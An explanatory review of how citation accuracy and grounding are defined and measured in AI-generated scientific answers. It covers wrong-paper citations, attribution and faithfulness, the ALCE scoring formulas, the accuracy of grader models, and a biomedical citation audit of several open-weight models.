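# Grounding and citation accuracy in AI-generated scientific answers

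## What a citation in a generated answer tells the reader

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now often include references when they answer scientific questions. A citation in such an answer links one claim to one source. It is usually an identifier: a web address, a DOI (a permanent code for a published article), a PMID (the number of a record in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers) or an NCT number (the registration number of a clinical trial). Grounding is broader than citation and refers to how far the answer as a whole rests on real evidence. An answer can be well grounded even if one of its citations leads to the wrong paper.

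Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, uses the term "wrong-paper citation" for a citation to a source that exists but does not support the claim. In a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, a model answering a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%. It cited PMID 34407296, which belongs to an ophthalmology study with nothing in it about vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the model had named the right trial in its prose, but the identifier was wrong. PubMed numbers its records in one long series, so a mistaken PMID will usually belong to some other real paper, and a reader who only checks that the link works won't notice the error. Jeong suspects that such a citation does more harm than an obviously invented reference, because readers tend to trust a working link, but has not tested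 this.

### Five questions about one citation

A careful reader could ask five things about the vaccine claim and its reference:

1. Is the claim true?
2. Does the source exist?
3. Is the source on the topic of the claim?
4. Does the source support the claim?
5. Did the model use the source in producing the claim?

The vaccine claim is roughly true and its source exists, but the source is off topic and doesn't support the claim. Jeong did not test whether the model had used the source, but a study that contains nothing about vaccines is very unlikely to have supplied a figure for vaccine efficacy.

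Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. A model can report a trial's result correctly but attach a registration number that no trial has. In Jeong's tests, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, invented trial numbers "based on training knowledge". A source can exist but be about a different subject, like the ophthalmology study, or like an environmental-chemistry paper cited in the same tests for a claim about myeloma, a blood cancer. A source can also be relevant without supporting the claim. For example, a trial of a drug in adults does not show that the drug works in children. Finally, a source can support a claim without having contributed to it, because the model had already learned the fact in training and added a page that supports it.

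A source can be on the same topic as a claim without supporting it, and the difference is easy to miss. When a non-expert checked a sample of Jeong's citations, they accepted many that the language models used as graders had rejected. Either the models' grading was too strict or the non-expert mistook a shared topic for support, and Jeong could not tell which without medical experts.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a cited link opens, whether the page is on the topic of the claim, and whether the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. Among the eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they compared, at least 94% of links opened, but the share of citations whose pages supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The link test only approximates whether a source exists, because a paywall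 or a server that blocks the request counts as a failure even when the source is real.

### Support: the "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a fairly exact definition of support, called "attributable to identified sources". A statement s is attributable to passages P from a body of documents if an ordinary listener would agree, at a confidence level the evaluator chooses, with the sentence "According to P, s". The definition also fixes a time, because the truth of some statements depends on the date, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" or claims about the latest trial of a drug.

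The main example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which a system answers "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence alone, so the evaluator first has to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out". The source paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. It does not give his age at the release, but the statement passes because a reader can work it out from the two dates.

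Other cases are less clear. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim, a judge must already know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. Judges must choose how much background knowledge to use, and careful judges can choose differently. Specialised science involves far more of this knowledge than a question about films.

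The expansion step matters because citations in generated answers are often attached to sentence fragments. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer about penguins in which a reference follows the single word "tallest", although the claim that needs support is that the emperor penguin is the tallest in the world. In longer passages, a reference at the end of a paragraph may be meant to support only the last sentence or all of them. Onweller and colleagues treat it as covering every preceding sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. That fits how models commonly cite, but a narrower rule would give the same report a different score.

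Some claims have no citation. In another of Wallat and colleagues' examples, the question is how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer has citations on "novel" and "the choice", which only repeat the question, but none on "three months", which is what the reader wanted to know. The answer would be badly sourced even if every citation supported the words it was attached to.

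Grounding is a judgement about the whole answer. Jeong measures it with a checklist for each question, and some items require the answer to back a particular claim with real evidence. An answer can satisfy such an item with one good citation even if another citation points to the wrong paper. In Jeong's audit, 15.9% of the citations that led to a real record pointed to the wrong paper, and these errors had no detectable association with whether the answer met the grounding items.

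None of this shows whether a claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left factual truth out of their definition and treated the quality of the source as a separate matter. Wallat and colleagues likewise point out that a model can repeat a false statement from an unreliable document and cite that document correctly. In the vaccine case, the figure is roughly correct but the reference does not support it.

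### How an answer gets its citations

Whether a model used a source depends first on how the system made the answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence and sorts them into seven approaches, which have no settled names. For a reader, the main difference between the approaches is when the system brings in documents, if it does at all.

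A model without access to documents writes from parametric memory, the information stored in its weights during training. It generates a citation the same way it generates the rest of the sentence, by predicting likely text. Some citations may be exactly right, such as those to famous papers, while others may have a wrong digit or be entirely invented.

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search program finds passages that match the question. Software adds them to the model's context, the text the model works from as it writes, and instructs the model to base its answer on them. This was the most common approach in the survey. Schreieder and colleagues point out that RAG does not produce citations by itself, so the builder has to add a way to produce them, often by numbering the passages and telling the model to put the right number after each statement. Cohere's Command R+, a model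 trained for this kind of work, predicts which passages are relevant, then predicts which ones to cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes one with them. A system of this kind picks its references from a short list of real documents, which largely prevents citations to documents that don't exist. It can still pick the wrong number, or write something it learned in training and attach a number anyway.

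A tool-using agent chooses what to look up. Jeong gave each model ten biomedical search tools, including PubMed and the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and let it alternate between reasoning and searching for up to ten rounds before it answered. Searching was optional, and each of the three models in Jeong's main tests sometimes answered from memory instead. The finished text does not necessarily show the reader whether the model searched.

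Other systems add citations after writing the text. In the simplest version, a model writes an answer from memory and a search program then looks for pages that match each claim. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the search did not influence the writing. They say the same of systems that retrieve documents, write from them, and then run a new search for references. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. They found a trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how often those citations are correct, and that the quality of both methods depended mainly on retrieval.

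Deep research systems, in which one or more agents search many sources and write a long report, can combine these approaches. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a design in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel. According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a separate citation agent then reads the documents and the finished report and decides where references belong. This is a milder problem than searching for new sources after the report is written, because the documents did feed into the report. But the citation agent places each reference by comparing texts, without a record of which document led to which sentence.

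*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) describes "attribution-first" systems, in which the model selects evidence before it writes, then writes from it. This keeps a strict correspondence between evidence and text but requires several calls to the model for each answer.

Product documentation sometimes warns users that a link may have been added after the answer was generated. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes the links beside Gemini's answers as sources and related content, which may include content related to parts of the response. An earlier help page, about a button that lets users double-check an answer with Google Search, told them that a linked page is "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response".

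### Whether the source led to the claim

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gave separate names to two relations that researchers had been calling "attribution". Corroborative attribution, which Rashkin and colleagues' test checks, means that the source supports the claim. Contributive attribution means that the source caused the model to produce the claim.

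The papers that corroborate a sentence would support it whichever model wrote it. Contribution depends on the particular model, and establishing it means asking what that model would have written without the source. Worledge and colleagues define contribution in terms of training data. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres, and someone retrains it without one document. If the retrained model answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", then on one of their measures the document contributed to the original answer. If it answers 3,475,000 metres, the document did not contribute, because the content is unchanged.

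Training a large model again for every document is out of the question in practice. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the same idea to the documents in a model's context, where the comparison is much cheaper. One removes a passage and measures how far the probability of the statement falls:

effect of a passage = log p(statement | full context) − log p(statement | context without the passage)

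A large value means that the model would have been much less likely to write the statement without that passage. A value near zero for every passage suggests that the statement came from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also explain that when a model misreads a fact in a paper and writes something false, a contributive method can find the passage it misread. A corroborative method, which searches for support, may find nothing because no passage supports the false statement.

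Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved into the model's context, supports the statement, and causally affected it. In their example, a model answers the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with "Berlin" and cites two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from document 1, that citation is faithful. If the model drew the answer from its training and then cited document 1 because it agreed, the citation is correct but not faithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The citation of document 2 is also post-rationalised, and it is wrong because only the word "Berlin" connects the document to the answer.

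The faithful and the post-rationalised reference to document 1 look the same on the page. Removing the document may not distinguish them either, because a model that learned the capital of Germany in training will answer Berlin with or without it. Wallat and colleagues accept that a faithful model may keep its statement after someone changes the relevant passage, provided that it now relies on other evidence or memory. Checking this requires some view of the process inside the model, so they used an indirect experiment instead, in which they found signs that Command R+ often post-rationalises.

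"Faithfulness" does not always have this causal meaning. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), for instance, uses "citation faithfulness" to mean only that the cited source supports the claim, and contrasts this with whether the source exists. A high faithfulness score in this sense may not show whether the source influenced the answer.

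Researchers also disagree about whether a model should cite a document it did not draw on. Buchmann and Gurevych argue that citations exist to let readers verify the answer, so a model should cite the relevant document even when it already has the information from training. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model that answered from memory should cite itself or give no citation. Buchmann and Gurevych seem to have the better case for a scientist who will open the paper, because a supporting paper is just as useful for checking a claim whether or not the model drew on it. Wallat and colleagues are thinking of fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and a simple check of support may be hard. Readers who cannot make that check trust the model to have worked from the document, and if the citation is post-rationalised, that trust is misplaced even when the document supports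 the answer.

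## How graders decide whether an answer is grounded

Graders judge the evidence in an answer at two levels. For the whole answer, they compare the text with a rubric, a list of requirements like Jeong's checklist. Model judges agreed much more closely when the checklist items were fixed in advance than when they scored freely. The judge read only the answer and the record of its tool calls. It could confirm that a claim had a PMID, but it did not open the cited paper.

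To check citations, a grader reads each cited source and decides whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a single deep research report can contain hundreds of claims and that checking one can take hours. Many studies therefore use automatic graders, and their results depend on how accurate those graders are.

### Recall and precision in ALCE

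*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to grade cited answers reproducibly without human raters. Most later metrics either reuse its two citation scores or are attempts to fix them. In ALCE, a system receives a question and a large collection of 100-word passages. It writes an answer in which each sentence can cite up to three passages. The questions come from three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 (questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five").

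The grader is an entailment model, a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Write E(passages, sentence) = 1 if the model finds that the passages imply the sentence, and 0 if it does not. For a sentence s and one of its citations c:

recall of s = 1 if s has at least one citation and E(all passages cited for s, s) = 1; otherwise 0

c is irrelevant if E(c, s) = 0 and E(the other passages cited for s, s) = 1

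precision of c = 1 if the recall of s is 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

An answer's recall is the average score of its sentences, and its precision is the average score of its citations. For recall, a sentence's cited passages are judged together, so two passages that each support half the sentence can earn full credit. For precision, a citation loses credit if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. A second source that supports the whole sentence does not lower precision. Gao and colleagues allowed this because human authors often cite extra sources for important claims, and readers may want them, for instance in medical advice.

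A system can easily raise its citation recall and precision without answering the question well. When Gao and colleagues used the top search result as the answer and cited that result as the source, both scores reached 99.4% on ASQA. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness, and the copied passage scored poorly on fluency.

A system can also give correct answers with bad citations. On ASQA, an early 2023 version of ChatGPT gave 40.4% of the expected short answers when it had the passages, with a citation recall of 73.6%. Without them it still gave 38.3%, but citation recall was only 26.7% when a search program attached the best-matching passage to each sentence afterward. Many of its sentences were correct but didn't resemble any passage the search had found.

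### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a four-sentence answer to a question about an imaginary blood-pressure drug, with five citations to papers A to E. All five papers exist. ALCE treats each sentence as one claim.

| Claim | Cited papers | What the papers contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The drug lowers systolic blood pressure by about 8 mmHg in adults. | A | A trial with this result | 1 | A: 1 |
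| 2. The effect lasts at least a year and is similar in men and women. | B, C | B shows that it lasts a year; C compares men and women | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| 3. The most common side effect is a dry cough. | D | A study of bird migration | 0 | D: 0 |
| 4. No trial has included pregnant women. | E | A review that states this | 1 | E: 1 |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/5, or 80%. Neither B nor C alone supports all of claim 2, but both get credit because the claim needs both.

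Suppose a whole-answer rubric has three items: the answer gives the size of the effect, backs the effect with real evidence, and states that there are no data on pregnancy. The answer scores 100% because paper A satisfies the evidence item and no item covers the cough. Adding an item that asks for evidence on side effects might not help, because a judge that does not open paper D could accept its identifier as evidence.

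The effect of a wrong-paper citation on the ALCE scores depends on where it occurs. Suppose D does report the cough and C is the paper about birds. Recall is still 75%, but precision falls to 60%, because neither B nor C gets credit when claim 2 isn't fully supported. If B had supported all of claim 2 by itself, recall would be 100% and precision 80%, even though the answer would still cite a wrong paper.

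### Choices that change the score

The answer about the drug gets quite different scores under other reasonable rules. In the last two rows, the model has deleted the citation to paper D and left claim 3 without a source.

| Scoring rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE's formulas, with the full text of each paper | 75% | 80% |
| The same formulas with abstracts only, if C's abstract omits the comparison of men and women | 50% | 40% |
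| Half credit for partial support, first citation of each sentence only | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Claim 2 split into two claims, each with its own citation | 80% | 80% |
| Citation to D deleted, uncited claims counted | 75% | 100% |
| Citation to D deleted, uncited claims ignored | 100% | 100% |

A scientific paper is much longer than ALCE's 100-word passages, so a grader has to choose how much of it to read. Abstracts are convenient but often leave out subgroup results, side effects and exact experimental conditions, so a correct citation to one of these details will look unsupported to a grader who reads only the abstract. The main studies of graders did not compare scores based on abstracts with scores based on full papers for the same citations, so the size of this error is uncertain.

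The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared systems for checking the claims in deep research reports. Four fact-checkers, most of which judge claims from short search snippets, gave the right verdict on 52.5% to 58.5% of claims. DeepFact-Eval, which summarises whole documents and then searches them for details the summaries missed, was right on 83.4%. All five systems ran on GPT-4.1, but they also searched differently, so reading more of each document may explain only part of the gap. The snippet-based checkers tended to reject supported claims. One of them, SAFE, recognised only 40.6% of these. Grading from abstracts would probably err in the same direction.

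Partial support causes a different problem, because ALCE's entailment model can only answer yes or no and sometimes penalises a reasonable citation. Suppose paper C covered both halves of claim 2. The answer would have better evidence, but B would lose its credit, because B does not support the whole sentence and C now supports it without B. Precision would fall from 80% to 60%. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case of this kind and proposes scoring each citation against the smaller claims inside the sentence. Gao and colleagues knew their formula could do this, and their human evaluation gave credit to a citation that partly supported a fully supported sentence. They also tried asking ChatGPT to recognise partial support, with poor results.

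At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, graders labelled each pair of sentence and passage as full, partial or no support, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*). To save money, they graded only the first citation of each sentence. In the worked example, they would give B half a point for claim 2 and not check C, even though the two papers together fully support the claim.

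Splitting sentences into smaller claims deals with some of these cases, but a fragment may lose the drug or patient group that the full sentence was about. Huang and colleagues kept whole sentences to avoid such errors, and treated a sentence as unsupported if any part of it was unsupported. Even people find some extracted claims hard to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation did. The researchers had often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Without those claims, agreement rose to 75% and 81%, respectively.

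How graders treat uncited claims matters because a model can improve its precision by citing less. Gao and colleagues gave every uncited sentence a recall of zero, reasoning that almost every sentence in a generated answer contains information that needs a source. This penalizes the few sentences that don't, such as "I'm happy to help", and some later metrics leave those out, but someone must then decide which sentences they are. If the grader ignores everything without a citation, the drug answer gets a perfect score even though its claim about the cough has no evidence.

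Uncited sentences made a large difference to scores at TREC. The organisers' GPT-4o system scored 0.65 for precision and 0.40 for recall. The graders looked at no more than one citation in each sentence, so the entire gap came from sentences with no citation. Readers would miss this gap if a report gave only precision.

### How accurate entailment models are

Gao and colleagues tested their grader, an entailment model, by asking paid human raters to judge a sample of answers. The model's verdicts matched the raters' in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. It was weakest at detecting irrelevant citations. When it flagged one, the raters agreed only 66.1% of the time, mainly because the model could not recognise partial support.

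These errors mattered less for comparing systems. The three tested systems ranked in the same order on human and automatic scores, and for two of them the scores were very close. The third system wrote four answers and kept the one with the best automatic recall. Its recall on ASQA was 83.9% when scored with the entailment model and 79.3% when scored by the raters. Selecting answers by automatic recall seems to have raised that score more than it improved the citations.

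*A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at partial support by testing whether seven automatic metrics could distinguish full, partial and no support. The test used 12,681 pairs of a statement and a cited web page from an earlier study of AI search engines, in which people had labelled 6,616 as full support, 1,445 as partial and 4,620 as none. Most of the web pages were too long for the metrics, so the researchers split them into chunks of at most 150 words.

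They compared the metrics by AUROC, the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen pair with more support higher than one with less. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The best metric overall was AutoAIS, an entailment model of the same type as ALCE's. It scored 92.7% at separating full support from none, 82.3% for full against partial, and 74.2% for partial against none. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, did better at separating partial support from none, with 79.9%.

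Automatic metrics are fairly good at catching citations to irrelevant papers, such as a paper about birds cited for a claim about blood pressure. They are much less reliable when a paper supports a claim's main finding but not the dose, population or comparison it states. These cases can be important in science because a claim that omits one condition may be false.

A grader that works well on one dataset can also fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic metrics on four datasets in which people had judged whether evidence supports a sentence from a generated answer. The table gives the AUROC (from 0 to 1) for three of the metrics and for Claude Opus 4.8 used as a model judge.

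| Grader | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | Stanford-GenSearch (AI search engines) | ExpertQA (experts' questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck, an entailment-style model built for checking claims | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

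The general entailment model was the best of the eight metrics on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. None of the eight scored near the best on all four datasets. Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the metric with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth. On average, the chosen metric scored 0.172 below the best metric for the fourth dataset, which was worse than using the general entailment model on every dataset.

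The entailment model may have failed on LFQA partly because the evidence was long, averaging 321 words against 103 in AttributedQA. On a fifth dataset, with long answers but short quoted evidence, the model was again the best metric, scoring 0.80. But doubling the amount of text it could process did not improve its result on LFQA. When Ding and colleagues compared only evidence of similar length, it still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA. The cause remains unclear, but it does not seem to be a fault of entailment testing in general, since a second entailment model, trained on fact-checking data, scored 0.72 on LFQA.

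The ExpertQA column is probably the most relevant to scientific answers, because its questions come from specialists. Seven of the eight automatic metrics scored lowest there, and none of the eight scored above 0.62. Ding and colleagues recommend testing any grader on a human-labelled sample of the kind of answers it will score.

### How accurate model judges are

Claude Opus 4.8's performance did not collapse as the entailment model's did, and it clearly outperformed the automatic metrics on ExpertQA. But it cost about a hundred times as much and returned a usable score for only 408 of 480 items. If the missing items were unusually hard, its results look better than they should. Counting each missing item as a guess lowered the ExpertQA result from 0.73 to 0.71.

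Ding and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. The models' accuracy against the human labels was around 90% on AttributedQA and around 60% on ExpertQA. Evidently, two models from different companies can share a standard of support that differs from the one people apply.

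Adding more judges may not help much. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that each judge has its own threshold for what counts as support, and that averaging their scores or taking a majority vote still doesn't tie the result to a known correct answer. It proposes instead calibrating the score against reference examples with trusted labels and bounding the remaining error.

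Model judges are often too lenient. At TREC, trained human judges and GPT-4o graded answers from 45 submitted systems. On the 22 topics that the human judges labelled from scratch, they agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. The human judges found no support in 35% of the pairs, and GPT-4o found none in 18%. In many of the disagreements, GPT-4o chose partial support and the human judge chose no support. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* also found that its model judge was more lenient. In 85% of the disagreements between the model judge and the researcher, the model accepted a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not.

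On another 14 TREC topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of the increase may come from people accepting labels they would not have chosen themselves, so 56% is the better measure of independent agreement. Even so, GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the competing systems in a similar order. A lenient judge may overstate the support rates of two systems and still show which one cites better.

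Thakur and colleagues found evidence that some of these disagreements came from errors by the human judges rather than the model. They gave 537 of the disputed pairs to another person, who did not see the earlier labels. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original human judge about a third. Some of the original judges had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others seemed to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence or giving partial credit because the passage had a similar theme.

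*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures, reports much better agreement. It used GPT-4o-mini to sort material into categories for five tasks. Three people labelled 200 samples for each task, and the model's kappa with their majority verdict was between 0.79 and 0.88. The people also agreed closely with one another. Model judges may do well when the categories are clear enough for people to agree on them, which is often not true of partial support.

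### Experts and models checking research reports

Human labels are the standard in all of these comparisons, and Huang and colleagues tested how good such labels are for deep research reports. They recruited specialists with PhD-level training in fields such as public health and environmental engineering, each of whom had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the relevant area. The specialists proposed the research questions, and each chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking.

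About a quarter of the claims the specialists received were hidden tests with known answers. Some were simple, well-supported statements. For most, Huang and colleagues had taken a real sentence from the reports and inserted a realistic error, such as reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or attributing a finding to the wrong source. The specialists knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Since most of these claims contained an error, many of the wrong judgments were probably missed errors.

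The specialists then reviewed their verdicts in three further rounds. In each round an AI agent checked the claims, and when it disagreed with the current verdict, it supplied its evidence and the specialist decided whether to change the verdict. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%, as Huang and colleagues brought in stronger agents. On 13.3% of the test claims the specialists kept a correct verdict against a mistaken agent, and on 2.8% a mistaken agent misled them. Because the specialists looked again only at disputed claims, the study cannot separate the benefit of the agent's evidence from that of a second look.

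This procedure produced a benchmark of 944 claims from 20 reports, on which Huang and colleagues compared automatic checkers. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent they adapted for checking, accepted 98.9% of the supported claims, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. It tended to treat a source on the right topic as proof. DeepFact-Eval was more selective, and its accuracy rose from 83.4% with GPT-4.1 to 87.2% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

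DeepFact-Eval's lead may be somewhat inflated, because it was one of the agents whose objections shaped the labels. Its verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims built without it. Huang and colleagues examined the disagreements, attributed many of them to problems in the labels, and put its real accuracy at 94.7%.

DeepFact also uses a broader test than ALCE, because its checkers compare a claim with the scientific literature, including papers that the report never cited. This catches a claim that rests on an outdated or disputed paper, which ALCE would accept as long as the paper supports the claim. But finding support elsewhere in the literature does not show that the cited paper supports the claim.

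## Wrong papers in well-grounded biomedical answers

To learn whether good grounding goes with correct citations, researchers have to score both on the same answers. Jeong did this with OpenBioRQ, a benchmark of 12,553 biomedical research questions that were open when it was made.

Jeong chose these questions because they have no answer key. A question with a known answer usually comes with a known source, so a model can pass by repeating that source without checking what it contains. On an open question, the model has to find its own evidence and indicate where that evidence is insufficient.

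### Questions and checklists

About half of the questions come from research papers and trial registries. Most of the rest come from organisations that publish lists of unanswered medical questions, such as the James Lind Alliance and NICE, the body that issues health guidance in England. A language model extracted the questions and rewrote each one to make sense on its own. For example, the remark "the pathophysiology of PSVD remains unclear" became a question about the mechanism of portosinusoidal vascular disorder, a liver disease.

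Later research may have settled some of these questions. A model first judged this from the wording of the source alone and labeled none of the questions as answered. Jeong then had a program collect later papers and trial results for a model to judge from, which changed the label of 56.5% of a sample of 200 questions. This procedure found no resolved questions among the 657 hardest, although it could miss an answer that appeared only in a guideline or a narrative review.

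GLM-5.1 from Zhipu, Qwen3.6 from Alibaba and DeepSeek-V4 from DeepSeek answered the questions using the ten search tools. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Before any grading, another model wrote a checklist of five to eight items for each question. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. The table shows the checklist for a question about the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, and whether treatments aimed at it could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease.

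| Type of item | What the answer has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Name better sleep or orexin blockers (a class of sleeping drug) as ways to increase clearance | 3 |
| Mention | Name the position of AQP4, a water channel, as a target | 2 |
| Acknowledge | State that no treatment aimed at this system has entered trials for Alzheimer's | 3 |
| Acknowledge | State that better clearance may not be enough to alter the disease | 3 |
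| Ground | Cite real preclinical evidence, such as a 2013 study by Xie and colleagues | 2 |
| Avoid | Not claim that such treatments are proven in humans | 3 |
| Avoid | Not invent trial results or citations | 2 |

A model judge gives each item a verdict v of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met). For an item about something to avoid, 1 means that the answer avoided it. If w is the weight of an item, then:

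score = (sum of w × v over all items) / (sum of w over all items)

The weights in the example add up to 18, so an answer that meets every item except the grounding one scores 16/18, or 0.89, far above the 0.5 that counts as solving the question. An answer that cites Xie and colleagues correctly can attach wrong papers to its other claims and still score 1, because no item requires the judge to open those papers.

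With the checklists, the rank correlation between the scores of different model judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82.

Jeong also tested stronger models on 423 of the hardest questions. Gemini 3 Pro solved 28.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 37.8% and GPT-5.5 solved 59.6%. GLM-5.1 graded the answers. When Opus 4.7 graded them instead, no model's result changed by more than about four percentage points. But the citation audit covered only the three open-weight models, so the results below don't show how often the stronger models cite wrong papers. Jeong has released the stronger models' full answers, so others could check this.

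### The citation audit

The audit first tested whether each identifier led to a real record. An early version counted temporary database failures as missing records and overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold. In the corrected version, about 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7%) had no record. Nearly all identifiers from Qwen3.6 (99.6%) and DeepSeek-V4 (99.8%) existed, but only 84.7% of those from GLM-5.1 did. Most of GLM-5.1's invented identifiers were trial numbers.

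To test support, GLM-5.1 read the title and abstract of each real record and judged whether the record supported the claim, partly supported it or did not support it. Only a citation judged not to support the claim counts as a wrong-paper citation. Opus 4.7, from a different company, then judged the citations independently.

| Model that wrote the answers | Wrong paper (Opus 4.7 judging) | Wrong paper (GLM-5.1 judging) | Partial support (GLM-5.1 judging) | Full support (GLM-5.1 judging) | Real citations |
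|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 7.6% | 13.1% | 45.8% | 41.2% | 3,342 |
| Qwen3.6 | 13.0% | 20.2% | 49.9% | 29.8% | 1,210 |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.9% | 56.7% | 39.2% | 4.1% | 97 |
| All three | 10.6% | 15.9% | 46.7% | 37.4% | 4,649 |

The overall rate of 15.9% mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which wrote 72% of the citations. Weighting each model equally would give a rate of 30.0%, but that figure depends heavily on GLM-5.1's 97 citations. Neither average is a good estimate of another model's rate. It is more useful to know that both judges ranked the models in the same order, and that even DeepSeek-V4, which almost never invented an identifier, regularly cited wrong papers.

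GLM-5.1 graded the other two models' citations more strictly than Opus 4.7 did, and its own less strictly. This could be bias toward its own work, but 97 citations are too few to tell.

GLM-5.1 rated 46.7% of citations as partially supporting their claims, its most common verdict, while Opus 4.7 gave that rating to 28.1%. The two judges differ by about five percentage points on wrong papers but by nearly nineteen on partial support, so a reader who wants every citation to fully support its claim would reach very different conclusions depending on the judge.

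Some of the partial cases are probably failures. Jeong had 25 of them judged again under a stricter yes-or-no rule, which rejected papers that studied the wrong population, pointed in the wrong direction or only touched on the subject. Ten failed, so Jeong puts the upper bound for wrong papers at about 25%. Applying the same proportion to GLM-5.1's larger group of partial cases would give about 35%. A sample of 25 is too small to support either figure firmly.

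Two technical problems could have inflated the main rate. First, in about 11% of cases, the program that extracted claims picked up only a fragment of a reference, so the judge had no claim to assess and tended to answer that the paper gave no support. Jeong corrected this, and the table shows the corrected rates. Second, the judges read only abstracts. When a judge read the full text for 149 citations, however, 16.1% were still wrong papers, slightly more than with abstracts alone.

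Trial numbers were less reliable than PMIDs. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, 20.3% of trial numbers and 13.0% of PMIDs led to a source that did not support the claim. Both figures are higher than that judge's overall rate of 10.6%, and Jeong does not explain why, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

### How well people agreed with the judges

The two model judges, GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7, agreed fairly well on which of 118 sampled citations were wrong papers (kappa 0.755). They agreed much less with a person. One of the study's authors, a non-expert, labelled 50 citations without seeing the models' verdicts and marked 6 as wrong papers, while GLM-5.1 had marked 18 and Opus 4.7 had marked 11.

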